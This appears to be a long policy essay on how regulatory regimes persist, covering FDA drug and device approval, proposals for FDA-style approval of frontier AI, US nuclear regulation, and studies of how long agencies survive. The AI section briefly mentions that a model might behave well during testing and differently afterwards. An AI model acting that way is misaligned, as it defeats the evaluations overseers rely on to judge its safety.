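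The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA could refuse a drug if the tests were inadequate, and it no longer had to prove fraud to act against products like Banbar. It could also inspect factories. But drugs went on sale by default if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180. The FDA also could not demand evidence that a drug worked.

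*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the standard explanation for laws like this the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs the public, which then pushes politicians to regulate. It traces this explanation to a long line of scholars. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter disputes it in *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA. In his account, as summarised by a former FDA official who reviewed the book in Asterisk, the elixir deaths at first got limited news coverage because most of the victims were African-American men. Sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Agriculture Department highlighted the death of a young white girl. On this view, the FDA and its allies in Congress made the deaths into a political crisis and used it to get powers they already wanted.

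That account fits most of the 1938 Act, which had been before Congress for years, but it fits the safety review less well. Carpenter holds that the FDA had wanted this power too, but Junod writes that the provision appeared just after the deaths, with relatively little discussion. The disaster therefore seems to have influenced the most important clause in the law more than it influenced the rest.

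In 1940 Roosevelt moved the FDA from the Agriculture Department, which also served farmers and food producers, to the Federal Security Agency, a forerunner of today's health department. This ended an obvious conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it made the FDA a drug regulator. The agency had gained the power to review drugs for safety while still in Agriculture, with that department's help. Its later reliance on university scientists might be partly due to the move, but the arrival of antibiotics and better trial methods would also explain it.

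### Judging effectiveness before the law required it

The 1938 Act mentioned only safety, but nobody can sensibly judge a dangerous drug's safety without asking whether it works. George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the agency had therefore decided it must consider effectiveness for lifesaving drugs. Officials also used this reasoning to refuse worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes, which they called "unsafe". This conversion of a safety rule gave the FDA a partial test of effectiveness.

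Carpenter's history attributes much of the FDA's rise to this quiet expansion. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of the book, describes how FDA officials worked with chosen professors and company researchers to replace doctors' testimonials with large controlled studies. In the 1950s they also began requiring companies to submit package inserts and marketing brochures for approval. If this is right, the 1962 law partly codified what the FDA was already doing.

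Figures that an official of the drug company Parke-Davis gave for the length of its submissions offer some support:

| Year | Product | Pages submitted |
|---|---|---:|
| 1938 | Epinephrine preparation | 27 |
| 1948 | Expectorant | 73 |
| 1958 | Another new drug | 430 |
| 1962 | Norlestrin, a contraceptive | 12,370 |
| 1968 | Ketamine, an anaesthetic | about 72,000 |

The submissions grew sixteenfold between 1938 and 1958, although the law still required only proof of safety. They grew almost thirtyfold over the next four years. The products differ too much for an exact comparison, and a contraceptive that healthy women would take for years probably needed more evidence than a cough medicine in any period.

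FDA staff could do only so much on their own. Seidman notes that much of the evidence companies submitted before 1962 still amounted to testimonials, and the FDA had no power to require proof of effectiveness.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey blocked its sale under the 1938 law, on the grounds that the company had not tested it adequately. But companies could still hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision, and the company had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten babies with deformities were born to women who had taken these tablets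 early in pregnancy, and the FDA found 17 American cases in all.

Senator Estes Kefauver was already holding hearings on the drug industry, and the FDA had helped draft a reform bill that was making no progress. Kefauver's subcommittee then leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October. The amendments did not include Kefauver's proposed price controls, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

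The amendments reversed the default, so a company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug before selling it. The company had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. It also had to send the FDA its laboratory results and a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, and investigators had to obtain the subjects' consent. Factories had to follow good manufacturing practice.

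Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, because people objected to the harm it caused, not to how well it worked as a sedative. Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the new rules, because tests on the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the harm and trials at the time were too small. They may be right, though Kelsey did stop the drug with weaker powers. The new controls on experimental drugs, by contrast, directly addressed how thalidomide had reached American patients.

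In the Colliers' template, thalidomide was the shock. It probably revived a stalled bill, but the bill's contents came largely from Kefauver, the FDA and more than a decade of agency practice. Both explanations of the regime are therefore partly right, Carpenter's about why the FDA had a workable system ready and the crisis view about why Congress turned it into law that year.

### Two temporary exceptions

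The effectiveness rule also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. In April 1966 the agency asked the National Research Council to evaluate them, and the council spent three years reviewing 3,000 to 4,000 drugs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 claimed uses and reports that only 12% of the drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed.

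This suggests that the FDA was not screening thoroughly for effectiveness in the 1950s, although most of the drugs were not useless. The FDA eventually closed about 2,225 cases with a finding that the drug worked for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. In 2016, almost 54 years after the law, fewer than a dozen proceedings were still open. They covered about 20 active ingredients, and the FDA let companies keep selling those drugs in the meantime. The exception lasted far longer than Congress can have expected, but it covered fewer drugs over time.

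For medical devices, the exception to full approval grew. In 1976 Congress extended pre-market review to devices but required full approval only for the riskiest class. Under section 510(k), makers of other devices had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before sale and show that their product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in 1976. Congress meant this as a temporary measure while the FDA sorted existing devices into classes, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

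In 1990 Congress allowed companies to compare a new device with one that had itself entered the market by comparison. A company could then compare a 2005 device with one from 1995, which had itself been compared with a 1975 device that nobody had ever formally tested. Every clearance also gave later applicants another product to compare theirs with, which is close to a textbook case of increasing returns.

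By 2011 about a third of new devices reached the market through 510(k) and 1% through full approval. Most of the others needed no review. The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as it relied on comparing new devices with older ones, and recommended replacing it. The Institute saw no public-health crisis, but it had too little information about how cleared devices performed to design a replacement, because 510(k) had required little evidence.

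The FDA had commissioned the study, but both the agency and the industry disagreed with the call to abandon 510(k), as FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported. The route survived, and *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) counts about 950 device approvals a quarter from 2016 to 2025, around 750 of them through 510(k).

### User fees: a regime with a renewal date

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drug applications. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years or it expires. Congress added a similar programme for devices in 2002 and renewed it in 2007.

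Congress can change the terms of the user-fee program each time it renews it. In 1997 it cut the deadline for a standard drug review to ten months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics objected that the fees made the FDA depend on the companies it regulated. Carpenter and two colleagues examined drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and argued that the rush to meet deadlines led to more safety problems after approval. FDA officials disputed their conclusion.

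The five-year limit works better than the one on the radio commission did, because the FDA, the companies and Congress all know well in advance what they will have to negotiate. It is less useful for deciding whether the fees should exist. The FDA's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because of the fees. If Congress let them lapse, it would have to find the money elsewhere, or the FDA would lose reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions. Each renewal therefore makes it easier to adjust the programme than to end it.

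### How much of this is lock-in?

Companies adapted to the regime, as Pierson would expect. After 1962 they made "regulatory affairs" departments central to their organisations and learned to plan research around the FDA's phases of clinical trials.

Economists soon argued that the 1962 amendments were too costly for the public. In the 1970s, Sam Peltzman estimated that they saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $350 million to $450 million through fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition. Seidman says this estimate rested on a long chain of assumptions, and policymakers received it coldly. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that Britain got considerably more new drugs than the United States between 1962 and 1971. This "drug lag" did not last. The former official writing in Asterisk reports that the FDA has recently been the world's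 fastest reviewer, so the system has lost one of its main drawbacks while the agency has kept its power to block new drugs.

Other countries copied the FDA. European governments had long accepted cheaper trials and less detailed applications, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American model and that many observers now consider Europe stricter. A company that sells in both markets gains from similar rules, so one might expect increasing returns. Governments may also have copied controlled trials because they work. Drugs can still poison people, and patients still cannot test them themselves. This constant need explains much of the regime's survival, but not the survival of 510(k), which Congress expected to be temporary.

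The regime can also weaken without any change to its statutes. The FDA has recently lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts, and its political leaders have overruled staff decisions.

### An FDA for AI?

In January 2024, Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* first asked whether pre-market approval would suit the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Carpenter's later paper with Carson Ezell defines approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as release, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

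Some features of drug approval could carry over to AI. Frontier developers, like drug companies, are few and well known, and training costs may keep them so. Large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably detect unreported ones. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper methods could weaken both conditions by letting smaller developers build powerful models.

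An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and at some point it becomes a different product. A rejected drug does no harm in storage, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it, so a regulator might need to approve training as well as release.

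Tests for AI are weaker too. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has comparable estimates for catastrophic harm from AI, or even a complete list of what might go wrong. AI companies rely on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the testers mostly look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

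Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, but they don't think either is permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and governments could learn from lighter AI rules how to write stronger ones. The history of the FDA suggests that a regulator can have the power to block products before good tests exist. The 1938 Act did not specify any testing method, and the modern randomised trial developed after it. As a result, makers exaggerated the benefits of a generation of drugs. That was tolerable for cough medicines, but Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning could fail badly if an early mistake with AI were catastrophic.

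*Certified Safe*, which cites their work, tries to meet some of these objections by borrowing from aircraft certification. Developers would need permission to start any training run above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment for each, and the developer could release the model only after passing those experiments. This answers the worry about theft and gives the regulator a defined product, but it does not supply the missing tests, and the proposal lists reliable experiments among its unsolved problems.

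AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more weight on incentives. Large technology companies can budget for fines, but a company that cannot sell without approval has to produce evidence. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that delaying approval also causes deaths, citing beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. Both points are sound, but the beta blocker comparison leaves out harm to people who never chose to use the product, which is a much larger concern with AI than with medicines.

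The idea briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said that AI models should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump postponed signing the planned order on 21 May (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The eventual order rejected mandatory approval but created a government benchmark for dangerous hacking abilities, which Just Security considers a sound foundation for a binding regime. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval again in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). Bills before Congress would require outside testing.

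By July the Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, was arguing that the White House might have created one in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had returned with new restrictions after being unavailable for weeks over safety concerns. Nobody outside the process knew what standard it had failed or later met. FDA officials in the 1950s also went beyond the text of their law, but a drug company at least had a statute to cite and a deadline after which it could sell.

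## Nuclear power: one agency to promote and to regulate

In 1940 Roosevelt moved the FDA out of a department that also served the food producers the FDA regulated. In 1954 Congress did the opposite with nuclear power, telling the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to build up a private industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Congress separated the two tasks in 1974. Since 2024 Congress and the White House have pushed the safety regulator partly back towards promoting the industry.

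### Civilian control in 1946

The army had run the project that built the atomic bomb. In October 1945, the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers help run a new atomic commission. President Truman supported it at first, and a House committee approved it. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against it, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely followed McMahon's plan. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five civilian members and gave the armed forces a liaison committee.

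A stronger military role was therefore a real alternative, but rejecting it had a limited effect. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the Act put weapons and secrecy first and gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology. The AEC's civilians spent their first years running a mainly military programme.

### Promotion and safety in one commission

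By 1954, US officials feared that other countries would turn to the Soviet Union if it built power reactors first. This Cold War rivalry gave the United States a reason to open up nuclear technology even though it did not urgently need more energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety.

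One practical argument for combining promotion and regulation was that few people understood reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) employed many of those who did. In 1956 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, advised against giving safety to a separate agency, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting qualified people.

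The AEC faced more pressure to promote nuclear power than to regulate it, partly because reactor construction was visible in a way that prevented accidents were not. The Joint Committee also wanted faster progress. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and the AEC wanted to show that private companies could do the job. AEC commissioner Willard Libby had warned in 1955 that the industry might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

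The licensing procedure reflected this hurry. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC could grant with safety questions still open if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. The company then needed a licence to operate the finished reactor. The two steps gave engineers time to solve problems, but by the second decision the company had already spent its money, which made a refusal much more costly.

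### Doubts the AEC kept to itself

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a type of reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

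The AEC refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August it approved construction by three to one, adding the word "conditional" to the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit in such circumstances, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the public was not harmed.

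A larger conflict followed when utilities ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The new reactors were also much bigger, and experts began to doubt that the building around a large reactor would hold if the core melted. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency system that floods an overheating core with water.

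The AEC was building a test reactor to check emergency cooling systems, but it diverted money from the project to breeder research. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. Walker and Wellock stress that the model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Public hearings later ran for 135 days and revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed about those rules.

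By then the AEC was also losing arguments over the environment. In 1971 a federal court ruled that its narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". AEC staff often imposed requirements that companies opposed, and in 1971 the agency proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from power plants by a factor of about 100, so critics oversimplified when they concluded that it would always put the industry first. Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the AEC's successor and might be inclined to give such efforts full credit, but even in their account the AEC's secrecy did lasting damage, because people had less reason to believe the agency when its safety claims were sound.

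### What the 1974 split changed

The AEC had tried a smaller reform in 1961, when it put its regulatory staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners, but the commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told companies that the AEC would no longer fight their political battles, because the industry was approaching maturity.

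Opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator, and the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 brought the idea new supporters with a different motive. President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would focus on licensing plants and presumably license them faster. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave civilian safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. About 6,300 employees went to the research agency and 2,000 to the NRC.

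After the split, officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, licensing procedures and rules, and the 1954 Act remained in force.

The NRC also inherited the AEC's assumption that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, it began with a valve that stuck open. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

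The NRC then tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data. The accident seems to have changed the regulator's practices more than the split had. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, still both helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The conflict between these tasks is milder than the AEC's was, because national governments license the reactors. The IAEA also has little power to impose safety measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that in 2022 the agency called for a protection zone around Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia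 plant, but nobody has put one in place. CAISI has both innovation and security tasks and, like the IAEA, does not license anything.

### Why the submarine reactor won

Nearly all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use gas, liquid metal or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

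In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. By the time utilities were ready to buy reactors, engineers had more experience with light water than with its rivals.

Experience matters because each reactor teaches designers, suppliers and operators something that makes the next one cheaper or more reliable. Suppose that the cost of a reactor falls by 10% every time the number built doubles. The *n*th reactor then costs

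$$C_n=C_1\times 0.9^{\log_2 n}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the first reactor of design A costs 100 and the first of design B costs 90, and B is always 10% cheaper at the same level of experience. If the navy buys eight of A, the ninth will cost about 72, while the first of B still costs 90, so a utility that wants one reactor will choose A. That purchase makes A cheaper still. If buyers switched to B anyway, its fifth reactor would cost about 70, less than the next A, but the first four buyers would have to pay extra so that later ones could save. They also could not be sure that B was better until somebody had built several.

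Manufacturers then increased the lead of light-water reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract more orders. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But utilities did order more plants, and in 1967 nuclear power made up 49% of the generating capacity they bought.

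Lessons from small reactors did not carry over to large ones as well as the simple formula implies. In the late 1960s companies were designing reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, but they had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Cowan's claim that experts considered light water inferior is also hard to test, because no rival had the same chance to improve. The AEC made the breeder a national priority and spent heavily on it, but did not produce a commercial breeder industry. Light water's lead may already have been too large, or breeders may have been too difficult. Cowan's account is therefore more convincing about why light water spread than about whether the country chose badly.

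The choice of design also shaped the regulator. The NRC wrote its rules mainly for light-water plants, and developers of other designs complained that the rules would delay them. Congress ordered an alternative set of rules in 2019, and the NRC approved it in March 2026.

### A ten-year limit on liability

Private insurers in the 1950s offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but probably not enough for a serious accident. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress provided more protection. Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident and committed the government to provide up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the bill's sponsors,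 chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily.

Anderson also used the bill to make the AEC more open after the dispute over the Detroit breeder. The bill made the expert committee a permanent statutory body, made its licensing reports public and required hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

Congress gave the scheme ten years, and it has never let it end for good:

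- The first extension took over in 1967, when the original term ran out.
- Congress renewed the scheme again in 1975 and 1988.
- The 2005 renewal lasted 20 years.
- The 2024 renewal lasts 40 years, to the end of 2065, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

Reactors that already have this protection keep it for as long as they operate, so each deadline affected only new ones. Renewal was therefore most urgent for companies that wanted to build or supply reactors. In 2023 the industry's trade body, NEI, argued in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that the 20-year extension then before Congress was too short. It asked for 40 to 50 years or a permanent law, and Congress later approved a 40-year extension.

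Opponents ask why new reactors still need this liability limit if they are as safe as their makers claim. Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* argues that the long extension shows Congress does not believe the claim of "inherent safety". That is a fair challenge to the advertising, although a very unlikely accident can still be too expensive for private insurers to cover, so the limit could be useful even for a reactor much safer than older ones. But the limit also gives companies less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

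Congress kept the liability limit but moved most of the cost from the government to the industry. According to PolicyRisk, reactor owners now fund a pool of more than $13 billion, with no direct taxpayer subsidy.

### The overhaul since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to add efficient licensing to its mission statement, make its reviews faster and more predictable, and lower some fees. A version of the mission statement on Surf Wiki now describes the agency as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The Act left safety regulation with the NRC but gave its staff a reason to treat slow decisions as failures.

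In May 2025 President Trump went further with four executive orders. One, Executive Order 14300, ordered a reform of the NRC. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Trump also called for quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

Much of the resulting overhaul was still at the proposal stage in the autumn of 2026. In March the NRC proposed shorter hearings to help finish licensing within 18 months. In July it released a 553-page licensing proposal (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). That month it also proposed to stop requiring plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely instead on specific limits. The agency says exposure would remain safe, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says workers and the public could receive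 higher doses. The changes proposed in September would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

In November the NRC moved to change the role of the expert committee that had questioned the Detroit breeder. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a new rule will focus the committee's reviews on novel designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change, which may save time on familiar designs but also gives the committee fewer chances to find unexpected problems.

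Other departments have begun to authorise reactors. The 1954 Act lets the Department of Energy approve its own reactors, including test reactors that companies build under contract with it. One of the May 2025 orders told the department to approve at least three, with the goal of starting a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026, and four met the deadline. In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use results from Energy Department or military reactors when they apply for commercial licences. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to the reactor rules completed under Executive Order 14300.

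This is displacement at the testing stage, because developers can now bypass the NRC and gather evidence under a department that also promotes nuclear power. Commercial power stations still need an NRC licence, so displacement has not yet reached them. Applicants must also show how their plant differs from the test reactor and that it meets the NRC's requirements. If the NRC came to accept the other departments' safety findings with little checking, it would still issue the licence, but those departments would in effect make much of the decision.

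The NRC's independence has weakened in other ways. At a House hearing in January 2026, critics objected that the administration had dismissed a Democratic commissioner without cause and required the White House budget office to approve all NRC rules. They argued that Congress had created the NRC to keep safety decisions away from the people promoting nuclear power. Supporters replied that the administration was removing obstacles that Congress had wanted gone.

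These changes came without an accident to prompt them. After years of little growth, forecasters expected electricity demand to rise quickly, partly because of data centres, and both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted far more nuclear power. A new group of developers also had designs that did not fit the old rules. Unlike the owners of existing plants, who had already paid to comply with those rules, these developers had little to lose from replacing them. This fits Pierson's view that large changes become possible once the forces sustaining an arrangement weaken, although the changes would not have happened so fast without a president willing to press the agency.

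Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find that the reforms have improved efficiency but warn that careless changes could undermine public confidence. The AEC's history supports this warning, since its haste in the early 1970s gave the industry's opponents some of their best arguments.

### The five questions

The answers to the first four questions differ for the AEC's double mandate, the light-water reactor and the liability limit.

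| | Double mandate | Light-water reactor | Liability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was another option close?** | Congressional staff considered a separate regulator in 1956 but advised against it | Yes, gas-cooled reactors looked strong at first | Perhaps: the bill for government-built plants failed narrowly |
| **What raised the cost of switching?** | Little; Congress split the AEC with one law | Experience, factories and rules built around one design | Builders and suppliers who would not proceed without it |
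| **Did it outlive its original conditions?** | Briefly; Schlesinger thought the industry nearly mature in 1971 | Yes, power stations do not need submarine reactors | Unclear, since private insurance may still be too small |
| **Did it change without repeal?** | Yes, the AEC separated its safety staff in 1961 | Yes, reactors became far larger | Yes, an industry pool replaced most government cover |

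The fifth question is whether something else explains the industry's course as well. Accidents are the most familiar candidate, but Three Mile Island cannot have started the American decline, because utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident. It did damage public support and lead to stricter rules, which probably discouraged new orders. The NRC still licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after it resumed full-power licensing in 1980. Accidents had a clearer effect in Japan, which closed all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

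Cost and demand explain more of the American record. Subsidies and rising gas prices had encouraged companies to announce plans for up to 30 reactors by late 2008. Gas prices then fell, and companies have finished only two of the reactors. Six others have licences that the NRC issued between 2015 and 2017 and that are still valid, but nobody has announced plans to build them. The Congressional Research Service reports that government forecasters expect electricity from a new nuclear plant opening in 2031 to cost 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.7 cents for gas and less than 6 cents for onshore wind or solar.

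Safety rules account for some of the cost of a reactor, so cost and regulation overlap as explanations. Light water's early lead may also have prevented engineers from developing a cheaper design. But the six unused licences show that permission to build does not guarantee construction. Faster licensing will lead to many more reactors only if they become cheaper or if customers such as data-centre companies will pay more for their electricity.

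## How long agencies, laws and executive orders survive

The regimes for telephones, medicines and nuclear power are famous partly because they lasted. Few books cover the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board, which the federal government later closed. Anyone who studies only the survivors will overestimate how common path dependence is. A few researchers have therefore counted whole groups of agencies, executive orders and laws, including the forgotten ones.

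### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. The finding fitted what many scholars already believed. Theodore Lowi wrote in 1979 that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive", as increasing returns would predict.

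Kaufman's method of comparing two dates misses many closures. If a government created 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, the method would count the 40 survivors in 1973 and none of the closures. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be less secure.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the first problem by following agencies from their creation. The sample covers 426 US agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and were large enough to appear in the government's official manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. Averaged over all the years the agencies existed, the termination rate was just under 4% a year. The Cato Institute, which favors smaller government, puts the yearly closure rate for American business establishments at roughly 10%.

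The main weakness of the 59% figure is that "ended" covers very different events. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government abolished it, but also if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining work. Four narcotics agencies count as terminated because the government replaced them with the stronger Drug Enforcement Administration. A change of name alone does not count, so the US AI Safety Institute did not count as terminated when it became CAISI. Kaufman and Lewis are both partly right, because the government often reorganises its agencies but rarely gives up their tasks.

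Politics strongly affects an agency's risk of being closed. Lewis used a hazard model to estimate the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. That chance was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, since an agency then has fewer defenders with the power to block its closure.

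An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age, but not quite as Lowi thought. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, dropped the temporary agencies and a few others, leaving 398, of which 227 had ended. The median survival time was 12 years. The risk started low, peaked about five years after creation and then generally declined. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that politicians need time to judge an agency because they mostly learn from rare events, such as a scandal or a disaster. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence.

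The decline after the peak could reflect increasing returns, as staff and clients become more attached to the agency. It could also occur because the weakest agencies close first, leaving sturdier ones. Lewis tested for such hidden differences between agencies in a later article and found no clear sign of them, but these tests cannot show what protects the older agencies.

### Which designs last longer

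That article, Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asks whether Congress can make an agency last by limiting the president's control over it. It uses 416 agencies from the same period and estimates how much each feature lengthens or shortens an agency's life, holding the others constant. Converting the coefficients into multiples of the expected lifetime gives:

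| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---:|
| Created by statute instead of executive action | 1.6 |
| Regulatory functions | 2.6 |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 1.5 |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | 3.2 |
| Budget outside the White House's normal review | 4.1 |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 |
| Temporary by design | 0.2 |

This is partly because a president can often close an agency that a president created, but closing a statutory agency usually takes an act of Congress. Lewis thinks another reason is that presidents change more abruptly than the typical member of Congress, so an agency that presidents cannot easily steer is more likely to keep doing things Congress can accept. Agencies with fixed terms and party limits last longer, even though these features do little to make closure harder, which supports this view. But the estimate for fixed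 terms is imprecise, and Lewis had no measure of the policies the agencies made.

As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because transport "should be no political football". But as president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and wanted a single department to run it.

A board or commission without other protections lasts about half as long as an agency with a single head. With both fixed terms and party limits, it lasts about two and a half times as long. These results do not show that independence always helps an agency survive. Lewis did not directly compare agencies inside and outside departments, but cites earlier work by Kenneth Meier suggesting that regulators inside departments may have a more favourable environment than independent commissions. Congress chooses these designs and may give the strongest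 protections to agencies it already values, so some of the apparent effect of the design may come from that support.

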